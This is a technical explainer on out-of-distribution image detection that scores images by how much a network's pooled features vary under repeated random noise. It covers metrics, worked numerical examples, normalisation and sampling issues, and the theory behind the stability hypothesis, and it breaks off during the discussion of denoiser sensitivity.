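# Detecting out-of-distribution images by the stability of internal representations under random noise

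## What is the stability idea, and what problem does it address?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data, or from some other reference collection. For images, a detector computes a score for each picture and compares it with a threshold. One family of scores is based on adding random noise to the picture several times and measuring how much the model's internal representation of it changes. The stability idea is the expectation that this representation will change less for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones.

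### Confident answers to the wrong pictures

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and a user then uploads a photograph of a fox. The classifier's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must add up to 100%, so it labels the fox as one or the other, perhaps as "dog" with 97% probability. It would also label a house as a cat or a dog, and nothing in the output would show that these answers are worthless.

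Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that its average confidence in its top prediction was 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax, the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities. It uses exponentials, so a modest lead for one class becomes near-certainty. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, call confident wrong predictions like these "silent failures".

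A new photograph of a cat is in-distribution (ID) because it comes from the same kind of data as the reference collection. The fox is near OOD because it resembles the ID data, and the house is far OOD because it does not. Benchmarks apply the same distinction to whole datasets. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as birds and trucks, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, count photographs of other objects as near OOD and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. They count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because it still shows a dog. The boundary between near and far is not sharp. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, Zhang, Yang and colleagues stopped sorting OOD datasets by meaning and sorted them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances between datasets, which gave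 three groups. Photographs of house numbers fell in the middle group when the reference was CIFAR-10 and in the far group when it was Tiny ImageNet.

"Familiar" is also ambiguous. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion models, which learn to recover clean images from noisy ones. In its main tests, the network is trained on CIFAR-10, but the reference collection is sometimes house numbers or faces. When it is house numbers, CIFAR-10 pictures count as OOD, even though the network was trained on pictures of the same kind. It is therefore unclear whether the stability idea should hold for pictures like the training data or pictures like the reference data, and the two answers can conflict.

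### Measuring a detector

No score cleanly separates in-distribution images from out-of-distribution ones. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), Valdenegro-Toro applies a digit classifier to pictures of clothing and finds that some clothing has very low uncertainty and some digits have high uncertainty. Any threshold therefore misclassifies some images of both kinds, and researchers need a measure that does not depend on the choice of threshold.

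The usual metric is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains it as the share of all pairs of one ID and one OOD test image in which the OOD image has the higher OOD score, with ties counting one half. A test set of five pet photographs plus the fox and the house gives ten such pairs.

| Images from least to most suspicious | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
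|---|---|---|
| pet, pet, pet, pet, fox, pet, house | 4 + 5 = 9 of 10 | 0.9 |
| pet, pet, fox, pet, house, pet, pet | 2 + 3 = 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| pet, fox, pet, house, pet, pet, pet | 1 + 2 = 3 of 10 | 0.3 |

Guessing achieves a score of 0.5. A detector that scores 0.3 does carry information, but in reverse, so flipping the sign of its output raises the score to 0.7. However, whoever deploys a detector usually has no labelled OOD images to check whether the sign needs flipping, and a flip that greatly improves the score on foxes may make it much worse on houses.

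Values below 0.5 occur in practice. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026), classifiers trained on one collection of amyloid plaque images (plaques are clumps of protein) scored below 0.5 on a second collection with the same class labels. The paper attributes this to the two collections being very similar, but similarity alone would only pull the value towards 0.5. The classifiers' confidence must also have tended to be higher on the second collection than on the first.

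AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how high they are. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on pure noise, but its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

A user does have to pick a threshold in the end, and FPR95 describes performance at one particular choice. Set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, then count the share of OOD images that it accepts as well. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested plain classifier confidence with CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures as OOD. The AUROC was 0.953, which sounds close to solved. The FPR95 was 34.7%, so one OOD picture in three got through. (Some care with the name is in order. Zhang and colleagues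 treat OOD images as the positives, so their figure of the same name is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC comes out the same under either convention.)

### The hypothesis

A neural network processes an image in layers. The numbers a layer computes for an image are called the image's representation, or features, at that layer. In image networks, these numbers usually form a stack of grids, one per channel. The stack can be large, and pooling reduces it to fewer numbers. For example, Rouzoumka and colleagues keep only the mean and standard deviation of each channel over all positions, so a layer with 256 channels yields 512 pooled features regardless of grid size.

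Scores based on a model's output can mislead, which is why it may help to look at its features. Classifier confidence does so in the way just described, and reconstruction error, the obvious output score for a diffusion model, has a similar flaw. To compute it, you add noise to a picture, let the model clean it up, and measure how far the result is from the original. Low error means that the picture is easy to clean up, but an OOD picture can be easier to clean up than an ID one. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show a model trained on celebrity faces producing plausible reconstructions of house numbers. They hope the features still carry information that the final output has lost.

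The stability hypothesis is a claim about those features. Write $\phi(x)$ for the pooled features of an image $x$ at one chosen layer, and $\varepsilon$ for random noise of a fixed strength. The average squared change in the features is

$$\Delta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,\lVert \phi(x+\varepsilon)-\phi(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

and the hypothesis is that this change is smaller for ID images than for OOD images, on average:

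$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathrm{ID}}\,[\Delta(x)] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathrm{OOD}}\,[\Delta(x)] .$$

Both sides of the inequality must use the same noise, model and layer. An inequality that holds in one layer of one network may fail in another layer or network.

The hypothesis says only that OOD images change more on average, which is weaker than what a detector needs. If nine of ten OOD images change slightly less than every ID image and the tenth changes enormously, the OOD average is higher, as the hypothesis requires, but the AUROC is 0.1. Comparing averages is therefore not enough to show that stability works as a score for single images, which requires checking how it ranks them.

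*RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) presented an early and direct version of the claim for random noise. It compared real photographs with AI-generated images, which is at best a special case of the ID/OOD split. It found that tiny Gaussian noise changed the features of real photographs less than those of generated images. The difference was clear in DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels or captions. It was much less obvious in ResNet-50, which was trained on class labels, and in CLIP, which was trained on captions.

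### Four quantities with one name

Researchers use "stability" (or "robustness", or the opposite, "sensitivity") for at least four different quantities, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

The hypothesis concerns only the stability of a single image's features. He and colleagues measure this, as do Javid and colleagues, who push a noisy picture a small step along random directions and record the response of a layer inside the diffusion network. *AdaSCALE* (2025) reports a related effect in an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, whose strongest activations shift more for OOD images than for ID images after a minor perturbation. However, the method selects which pixel values to disturb by their influence on the prediction, so the disturbance is not random noise.

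Other work also disturbs the image but measures only a single number at the end of the network, such as the classifier's confidence. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state an inequality much like the one above, but replace the average change in the features with the largest change in the output score that any perturbation within a small limit can cause. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) is closer to the random-noise approach. It draws Gaussian noise repeatedly and computes a final score from the median and spread of the outputs. A classifier's last step is insensitive to some changes in the features, so the features can change a lot without affecting the confidence. Near the border between two classes, a small change in the features can also cause a large change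 in confidence.

Rouzoumka and colleagues use stability to choose which layer of the network to read. They add noise to many ID images and compare how much a layer's features vary between images with how much they vary between noise draws. Their detector then flags an image if its features lie far from the average ID features. The score doesn't include that image's own response to repeated noise, so their results don't test the stability hypothesis.

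Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, keep the image fixed, redraw the detector's reference collection, and measure how much the image's score changes between redraws. They note that a "confidently wrong detector can be perfectly stable", so this kind of stability does not indicate correctness.

Much of the available evidence concerns output scores and layers. It bears on the hypothesis, but at one remove.

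*Geometric Stability* (Raju, January 2026) uses the word "stability" for a different measure that involves no noise. It splits a model's features into two random halves, computes the distances between all pairs of images from each half, and checks whether the two halves rank those distances alike. In Raju's tests on 170 pretrained vision models, this measure had no consistent link to how well models cope with corrupted images. Raju estimated how well each model's features support classification and measured how far that estimate fell when the images were heavily corrupted. After a correction for the initial quality of the features, the correlation between geometric stability and this drop was −0.03 on CIFAR-100 and +0.26 on CIFAR-10, so on CIFAR-10 the more stable models tended to lose more. DINOv2 ranks in the bottom quarter for geometric stability on five of Raju's six datasets, yet it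 is the network in which He and colleagues saw the clearest difference in response to noise.

### From directed nudges to random noise

An early and influential case of disturbing a picture to expose OOD inputs is ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017. ODIN does not use random noise. For each pixel it computes which direction of change would raise the classifier's confidence in its top class, nudges every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction, and reads the confidence again. (It also divides the raw outputs by a large constant, the "temperature", which flattens the probabilities.) To a first approximation, the gain in log-confidence is the size of the nudge times the summed steepness of the log-confidence over all pixels:

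$$\log S(\tilde{x}) \approx \log S(x) + \eta\,\lVert\nabla_x \log S(x)\rVert_1 ,$$

where $S$ is the confidence, $\tilde{x}$ the nudged picture and $\eta$ the size of the nudge. Liang and colleagues found that the steepness tends to be larger for ID images. The nudge therefore lifts ID pictures further, and the gap between the two groups widens. With both techniques together, the FPR95 of 34.7% in their CIFAR-10 test fell to 4.3%.

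ODIN's result appears to contradict the stability hypothesis, since familiar images respond more in ODIN. Both claims can be true, because ODIN measures the change in an output score under a perturbation in one chosen direction, whereas the hypothesis is about features under noise with no preferred direction. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of the looser claim that familiar images simply react less to being disturbed, since their reaction depends on the type of disturbance and what is measured.

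ODIN also lost its advantage in broader tests. With a standard CIFAR-10 classifier and six OOD datasets, Chen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.863 for ODIN and 0.898 for plain confidence. They attribute this to ODIN's perturbation, which raises the confidence on near-OOD images but barely changes it on ID images, where it is already high. They instead search for small perturbations that lower the confidence, which tends to fall further on OOD images.

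Using random noise removes the need to choose a direction in which to perturb the image. He and colleagues add weak Gaussian noise to an image and compare its features before and after. This requires no gradient or class label, so it also works on networks that aren't classifiers.

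## How is a stability score computed?

A stability score measures how much an image's features vary across repeated draws of random noise. Computing it requires a network with fixed weights, access to one of its layers, and a source of random numbers.

### The recipe

1. Make a noisy copy of the image, $a\,x+b\,\varepsilon$. Here $x$ is the image, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise (an independent random number for every pixel value), $b$ sets the strength of the noise, and $a$ scales the image itself.
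2. Run the frozen network on the noisy copy and save the feature map at one chosen layer.
3. Reduce each channel of the map to its mean and standard deviation over all positions. Together these numbers form one pooled feature vector.
4. Repeat with fresh noise until there are $R$ pooled vectors, $z_1,\dots,z_R$.
5. Compute the variance of each entry across the $R$ draws, and add up the variances.

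With $\bar z$ for the average of the $R$ vectors, the result is

$$T(x)=\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lVert z_r-\bar z\rVert^2 .$$

$T$ is the within-image variance, which equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the covariance matrix of the pooled features across noise draws. A high $T$ means the image is unstable, so a stability score can be $-T$ or any other decreasing function of $T$.

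Rouzoumka and colleagues average this number over many images to judge a layer. Without the averaging, each image has its own score.

For most networks $a=1$. Many diffusion models fade the picture slightly as they add noise, and then $a$ is below 1. The important quantity is the ratio of $a$ to $b$, which Rouzoumka and colleagues express as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, $\lambda=\log(a^2/b^2)$. Multiplying the whole noisy picture by a constant leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, which makes it a fair way to compare networks that expect differently scaled inputs. In one of their tests $\lambda$ is about 5.03, which gives $a\approx 0.997$ and $b\approx 0.08$. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the noise has a standard deviation of about ten grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

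The pixel scale is easy to get wrong. Noise of 0.05 on pixels between 0 and 1 is as strong as noise of 0.1 on pixels between −1 and 1. Randomness inside the network can also affect $T$. For example, some networks use dropout, which switches off random units during training. If dropout stays on when $T$ is computed, $T$ includes variation unrelated to the noise in the picture.

### What pooling keeps

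A channel with four positions holding the values 0, 0, 0 and 8 has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. Moving the 8 to a different position changes neither number. A channel holding 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0, so the two channels can be told apart by their standard deviations but not by their means.

Pooled features therefore record how strongly and how unevenly each channel responds across the picture, but not where it responds or whether two channels respond in the same place. If a layer's channels each respond to small patches, you could cut a photograph into tiles, shuffle them, and get nearly the same pooled features.

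Noise that moves a response from one position to another does not change the pooled features, so an image can have a low $T$ even though its feature map changes a lot. Averaging also reduces the noise. If the $n$ positions of a channel fluctuated independently, the variance of their mean would be $1/n$ of the variance at one position. Layers with large grids therefore tend to have a small $T$ for every image, and comparing raw values of $T$ across layers is misleading.

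### A worked example

Suppose that a layer yields just two pooled features, and that two images each go through the network three times with different noise.

| Image | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Mean | Variances | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.0, 2.0) | (1.1, 1.9) | (0.9, 2.1) | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| B | (3.0, 0.5) | (3.4, 0.1) | (2.6, 0.9) | (3.0, 0.5) | 0.16 + 0.16 | 0.32 |

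Image B has 16 times the within-image variance of image A, so A is more stable. If the stability hypothesis holds for this layer, B is more likely to be OOD.

The trace uses only the variances and ignores the correlations. In both images, whenever one feature goes up, the other goes down by the same amount, so their sum stays at 3.0 for A and 3.5 for B. This noise would not affect a later layer that used only the sum, but $T$ still includes the full variance of both features.

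The same numbers also yield the content-to-instability ratio, which describes the layer. Rouzoumka and colleagues define it as

$$\hat{R}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}_i(\bar z_i)}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}T(x_i)} ,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average pooled vector of image $i$ and $N$ is the number of images. (The $\hat R$ on the left is unrelated to the number of draws $R$.) The numerator is the between-image variance. Here the two averages are (1.0, 2.0) and (3.0, 0.5), whose variances are 2 and 1.125, for a total of 3.125. The average within-image variance is (0.02 + 0.32)/2 = 0.17. The ratio is 3.125/0.17, or about 18.4, so the features differ far more between these images than between noise draws.

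A little of that numerator is noise, because averaging three draws doesn't remove it all. The expected amount is the within-image variance divided by the number of draws, or 0.17/3 ≈ 0.06. That is negligible here, but a layer with no information about the image would still have an expected between-image variance of about a third of its within-image variance.

The score has a numerator because a layer can be perfectly stable and still useless. A layer that returned the same features for every picture, for example, would have $T=0$ throughout. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (An, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guards against the same problem in models that predict how a scene will change after a given action. It measures how far a visual disturbance moves the model's predictions, and separately counts how often two different scenes stay further apart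 than that. A model passes only if the disturbance moves its predictions little and different scenes remain distinguishable.

### What the score measures when the noise is weak

For weak noise, $T$ has a simple interpretation. If the noise is small enough, the pooled features $\phi$ respond to it approximately linearly:

$$\phi(ax+b\varepsilon)\approx\phi(ax)+b\,J\varepsilon .$$

$J$ is the Jacobian matrix of the features with respect to the pixels. Its entry $J_{jk}$ is the rate at which feature $j$ changes when pixel value $k$ changes.

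The term $\phi(ax)$ is the same in every draw, so it adds nothing to the variance. The rest of feature $j$ is $b\sum_k J_{jk}\varepsilon_k$. Since the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent and each has variance 1, the variance of this sum is $b^2\sum_k J_{jk}^2$. Adding up over all features gives

$$T(x)\approx b^2\sum_{j,k}J_{jk}^2=b^2\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top).$$

At low noise, the within-image variance is the noise variance times the total squared sensitivity of the features to the pixels. Rouzoumka and colleagues prove a version of this for diffusion features. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019) derive it for a classifier's outputs in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*. They add the variance as a penalty during training so that the classifier does not memorise wrong labels.

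The derivation requires the noise to be independent across pixels and equally strong at each one, but the noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. This fits a result from He and colleagues. When they replaced Gaussian noise with three other distributions at the same noise setting, average precision, another measure of how well a score ranks images, stayed between 84.6% and 85.4%.

The formula holds for any image, familiar or not, so it doesn't show whether training makes the Jacobian $J$ smaller at familiar images. In a network that only added and multiplied by fixed weights, and pooled only by the mean, $J$ would be the same matrix for every image, and so every image would have the same $T$. Differences in stability between images can arise only because networks and standard deviations are nonlinear, but nonlinearity doesn't guarantee them. For example, if a channel simply copies the brightness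 of a picture with $n$ pixels, the squared derivatives of its mean add up to $1/n$, and so do those of its standard deviation unless the picture is completely flat. At low noise, $T$ is therefore $2b^2/n$ for every picture that isn't completely flat.

The formula can become less accurate as the noise gets stronger. For example, a single feature that squares its input, $\phi(x)=x^2$, has derivative $2x$. With $a=1$, the formula therefore predicts a variance of $4x^2b^2$, but the exact variance is $4x^2b^2+2b^4$. At $x=1$, the predicted and exact variances are 0.0400 and 0.0402 when $b=0.1$, and 4 and 6 when $b=1$. At $x=0$, the formula predicts zero variance at every noise level, but the exact variance is $2b^4$.

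One can check the formula by doubling $b$, which should quadruple $T$. If it doesn't, the noise is too strong for the formula. The check is less conclusive in a diffusion model, because the network also receives the noise level as an input and $J$ can change with it. Still, Rouzoumka and colleagues found that within-image variance fell sharply as $b^2$ fell in both diffusion models they tested.

### Other ways to measure the change

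Instead of comparing the noisy copies with their own average, one can compare them with the features of the clean image. This is the quantity in the stability hypothesis, and Rouzoumka and colleagues state their low-noise result for it, with the faded image $ax$ as the clean one. It is related to the variance by an exact identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z-\phi(ax)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}[T(x)]+\lVert\mathbb{E}[z]-\phi(ax)\rVert^2 .$$

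The last term is a systematic shift, which occurs because noise can push a feature in the same direction in every draw. Unlike the variance, the distance includes this shift. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2022) adds noise to a network's weights rather than to images, but the expansion is the same. The linear term averages to zero, so the shift comes from the second derivatives and is proportional to $b^2$. Its square is proportional to $b^4$ and therefore vanishes faster than the variance as the noise gets weaker.

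With pooling, however, this agreement may appear only at very small noise levels. Suppose the channel that copies brightness has $n=1024$ pixels, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of the clean picture. Noise raises that standard deviation to about $\sqrt{s^2+b^2}$ in every draw. At $b=s/4$, the squared shift is about $b^2/64$, while the variance is $2b^2/1024$, or $b^2/512$. The shift therefore contributes about eight times as much as the variance to the squared distance from the clean features, because averaging over the pixels removes nearly all the randomness but none of the shift. Deeper layers behave in more complicated ways, but this example shows that distance and variance need not rank images alike, even at noise levels that look small.

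Luo and colleagues compare two noisy copies of an image, without using the clean image. The expected squared distance between two independent copies is twice the within-image variance, so two runs of the network are enough for a rough estimate of that variance.

Javid and colleagues measure the Jacobian more directly, with finite differences. They start from a noisy image, pick a random direction $v$ of length 1 in pixel space, and move the image a small step $\delta$ both ways:

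$$\frac{\phi(x+\delta v)-\phi(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\approx Jv .$$

Averaged over random directions, the squared length of this response is $\operatorname{tr}(JJ^\top)$ divided by the number of pixel values. Stepping both ways cancels the second-order term that causes the systematic shift, and for $\phi(x)=x^2$ the result is exact. Javid and colleagues use 32 directions and $\delta=0.1$. (They then keep only the three strongest components of the response, not the whole trace.)

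The step $\delta = 0.1$ is the length of the whole change to the picture, so each of the 3,072 pixel values in a 32 × 32 colour picture moves by only about 0.002. Gaussian noise with $b=0.08$ moves the same picture by a total of about 4.4, more than forty times as far. Noise draws therefore describe a much wider neighbourhood around a point than finite differences do. When Javid and colleagues changed $\delta$ to 0.05 or 0.15, none of their AUROCs changed by more than 0.001, which suggests that the response is linear over steps of this size.

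He et al. use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the clean and noisy feature vectors. It is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. They run DINOv2 on the clean image and on one noisy copy with $b=0.05$. In the worked example, if we use each image's average as its clean features, the second and third draws have similarities of 0.998 and 0.998 for image A, and 0.991 and 0.986 for image B. The two images rank in the same order as with $T$.

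He and colleagues describe the noise as probing the gradient of a smoothed similarity. But similarity is already at its maximum, 1, when there is no noise, so its slope there is zero and what weak noise reveals is the curvature. To leading order,

$$1-\cos\approx\frac{b^2\,\lVert (J\varepsilon)_\perp\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $(J\varepsilon)_\perp$ is the part of the change at right angles to the feature vector. Two things differ from $T$. Noise that only makes the features stronger or weaker, without changing their proportions, has no effect. The formula also divides by the squared length of the feature vector, and this can reverse a verdict.

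### Dividing by the size of the features

A third image, C, has draws (10, 20), (10.5, 19.5) and (9.5, 20.5). Its mean is (10, 20) and its within-image variance is 0.5.

| Image | $T$ | Squared length of mean features | $T$ divided by squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 5 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.32 | 9.25 | 0.035 |
| C | 0.50 | 500 | 0.001 |

Image C is the least stable of the three by raw variance, but the most stable after division. It is also the most stable by cosine similarity, which is above 0.999 for each draw. The network and the noise are the same in each case, so only the choice of normalisation determines whether C looks the most or the least likely to be out-of-distribution.

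One reason to normalise is that a feature's scale is partly arbitrary. In many networks, multiplying a channel by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten leaves every output unchanged but multiplies the channel's contribution to $T$ by 100. Another reason is that a strong response has more room to vary than a weak one.

Dividing by feature size mixes a second signal into the score. If unfamiliar images had the same $T$ as familiar ones but produced weaker features, the normalised score would flag them as unstable and might reach a high AUROC, even though stability contributed nothing. Unless feature size is also tested on its own as a detector, a good result for a normalised score (including cosine similarity) is weak evidence for the stability hypothesis.

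An and colleagues instead divide each distance by how much the representation normally changes from one moment to the next in the same recording. A single photograph has no next moment, but the variation among ID images can serve a similar purpose. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation over the ID images removes the arbitrary units and does not make an image score as more stable just because its features are large.

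Large features also affect the content-to-instability ratio, even though it divides the between-image variance by the average within-image variance. Including image C raises the between-image variance from 3.125 to about 140, but raises the average within-image variance only from 0.17 to 0.28. The ratio therefore rises from 18 to 500, although C has the highest within-image variance of the three images.

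### How many draws are enough?

A variance estimated from a few draws is itself very uncertain. For one feature that varies like a Gaussian, the relative error (the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true variance) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{R-1}} .$$

The last column of the table shows what this means for detection, assuming that every ID image has the same true variance, an OOD image has twice that variance, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID images.

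| Draws $R$ | Relative error | Chance of flagging the OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 31% |
| 25 | 29% | 79% |
| 100 | 14% | over 99% |

The three draws in the worked example are therefore a very small sample. Even if A and B had the same true variance, their estimated variances would differ by a factor of 16 or more about 12% of the time.

Having many features helps, provided that they don't all move together. Luo and colleagues work out the sampling variance of the estimate from the Jacobian, and their result implies a relative error for the whole trace of roughly

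$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{(R-1)\,k}},\qquad k=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}JJ^\top)^2}{\operatorname{tr}\big((JJ^\top)^2\big)} .$$

The number $k$ is effectively the number of independent directions in which the features move. With 512 pooled features that vary independently and equally, $k$ is 512, and five draws give an error of only 3%. If one direction dominates, $k$ is close to 1 and the extra features don't help. In the worked example, the two features always move together, so $k=1$. Real layers fall between these extremes, and $k$ can differ from image to image.

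More draws improve the estimate slowly. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) estimates the same sum of squared derivatives from random combinations of a network's outputs, and its relative error also falls only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times the computation. Finite differences don't reduce the computation, because each direction requires two runs. Javid and colleagues run their network 197 times per image, including 192 runs to measure sensitivity (32 directions, two sides and three noise levels). The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once, and an image takes 0.28 seconds.

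Estimating the score more precisely may not improve a detector much. When Javid and colleagues used three noise draws at each noise level instead of one, their average AUROC rose from 0.897 to 0.898. Doubling the number of directions from 24 to 48 raised it from 0.892 to 0.901. Their final score also includes reconstruction error, which dampens the effect of any change to the sensitivity part, and even a single noise draw comes with 32 directions. They conclude that most of the remaining variation comes from the clean images themselves, which extra draws cannot remove. If a busy ID photograph really has a higher $T$ than a plain OOD one, more draws make the detector more likely to rank them in the wrong order.

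### Setting the threshold

A value of $T$ means little on its own because it depends on the layer, the pooling, the noise level and the pixel scale. The usual remedy is to calibrate the threshold by computing $T$ for a set of ID images not otherwise used to build the detector, then setting the threshold so that 95% of them pass. With 500 calibration images, 25 lie above the threshold. He and colleagues similarly choose a cosine similarity threshold that most real photographs pass, which requires no generated images.

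Test images must then go through the same procedure, with the same number of draws. A score based on three draws varies more than one based on 25, so a threshold chosen with one number of draws gives the wrong error rate with the other.

The calibration set can be fairly small. With 500 images, the share of future ID images that pass will typically be within about one percentage point of 95%, and with 100 images, within about two. The detector of Rouzoumka and colleagues, which measures distance from the average ID features, had an average AUROC of 0.918 on one diffusion model with 100 reference images and 0.916 with the full set, so 100 images were enough to estimate the averages and variances it uses. AUROC does not involve a threshold, so this result does not test one.

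Detectors that combine several noise levels need to normalize $T$ first, because $T$ grows with the noise and the strongest level would otherwise dominate the sum. Javid and colleagues subtract the ID mean at each level and divide by the ID standard deviation, both estimated from 500 ID images.

Calibrating the threshold on ID images controls only the share of ID images wrongly flagged. It doesn't show what share of OOD images will be flagged, or even whether OOD images score higher or lower than ID images. If OOD images are more stable, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ID images may flag an even smaller share of OOD images.

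## Why might familiar images be more stable, and is it guaranteed?

At low noise, the stability hypothesis requires features to respond less steeply to pixel changes in familiar images than in unfamiliar ones. The low-noise formula doesn't establish that they do, and Rouzoumka and colleagues call their theory local rather than universal. How classifiers learn and the mathematics of denoising both give reasons to expect this difference, but each reason depends on conditions that real networks and images may not meet.

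### Flatness around the training data

A classifier trained on thousands of cat photographs learns to give the same answer even though the details vary. This training may also make its response less sensitive to small changes in those photographs, but there is no obvious reason it would do the same for images unlike them.

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, looked for this effect in networks trained on handwritten digits. They measured sensitivity as the size of the Jacobian of the class probabilities along closed loops through pixel space. Some loops passed through three training digits and blends of them. Others were random and almost certainly passed nowhere near a digit. Sensitivity dropped sharply near the training digits but stayed level along the random loops. It was also higher between digits of different classes than between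 digits of the same class.

The unfamiliar inputs in this experiment were blends and random pixels, not photographs of something new. A more serious problem is that the experiment measured probabilities, which come out of a softmax. If $p$ is the probability of the correct class, and the raw outputs are about equally steep everywhere, then

$$\lVert\nabla_x\, p\rVert \;\propto\; p\,(1-p)$$

approximately. The right-hand side is 0.24 at $p=0.6$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. A network could therefore look flat near its training data just because it is confident there, even if its features were no flatter than anywhere else. Novak and colleagues derived bounds of this form and checked them against 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so this is a realistic possibility.

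They also have evidence that doesn't depend on the softmax. Each unit in their networks is either on or off for a given input, and the slopes change only when a unit switches. Switches were rarer near the training digits. This means that the slopes stay the same over a wider area there, but they could still be large.

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added Gaussian noise to the input of one hidden layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. The noise vector was 10% as long as the input vector. The relative error shrank rapidly in the layers above. Their explanation is that a layer amplifies some directions more than others, and that training aligns the signal with the directions it amplifies most, while noise spreads over all directions.

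Suppose a layer with 100 inputs multiplies one direction by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, and the input noise is 10% as large as the signal. At the output, the noise is 1.4% as large as the signal if the signal lies along the strong direction, and 14% if it lies along a weak one. This difference comes entirely from the size of the output signal, since the output noise is equally large in both cases. The mechanism therefore predicts stability relative to the size of the features, which supports scores such as cosine similarity. It does not explain why the raw variance $T$ would be lower on familiar images.

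Arora and colleagues found that the alignment was much stronger after training than before, and weaker in a network trained on shuffled labels. But they measured it only on training images, so it is unclear how well OOD images line up with the strong directions.

### Evidence from disturbing the weights

Later studies have compared ID and OOD images more directly, but they changed the network's weights instead of the pixels. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) found that many small changes to a network's initial weights had almost no effect on the trained network's outputs for ID data, but did affect its outputs far from that data. This fits the idea that training constrains a network's behaviour only near the training examples.

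Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvature was about 203 on ID images, 1,228 on near-OOD images and 3,417 on far-OOD images. For ImageNet, the values were 702, 1,171 and 1,972. The stability hypothesis would suggest this ordering.

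Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, found the opposite ordering for a different quantity. They measured how steeply the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform guess changes with the weights. This slope was larger for ID images, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute to ID predictions being more peaked.

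The two orderings are compatible, and both may largely reflect confidence. With two classes, a more confident prediction has a steeper slope and less curvature at the raw outputs. The slope that Huang and colleagues use is proportional to $p-0.5$ there, while the curvature of the usual classification loss is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Going from $p=0.6$ to $p=0.99$ raises the first from 0.10 to 0.49 and lowers the second from 0.24 to 0.0099.

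In the first layer, the effect of random changes to the weights is proportional to the magnitude of the image's pixel values, whereas the effect of pixel noise depends on the size of the weights. The representation of a high-contrast image can therefore be sensitive to changes in the weights without being unusually sensitive to pixel noise. Flatness around the training data is plausible for a classifier's outputs, but this evidence gives little support for it in pooled features.

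### What a denoiser's sensitivity measures

For diffusion models there is an exact result. Let $y=ax+b\varepsilon$ be a noisy picture. Many clean pictures could have produced $y$, and an ideal denoiser returns their average, weighted by how plausible each one is given the training data and the noise. Call this average $D(y)$. Tweedie's identity expresses it through the density $p(y)$ of noisy training pictures:

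$$D(y)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid y]=\frac{1}{a}\left(y+b^2\,\nabla\log p(y)\right).$$

In words, the denoiser moves the picture towards regions where noisy training pictures are more common, then undoes the fading. Miyasawa's identity concerns the spread of the candidates around their average:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[x\mid y]=\frac{b^2}{a}\,\frac{\partial D(y)}{\partial y}.$$

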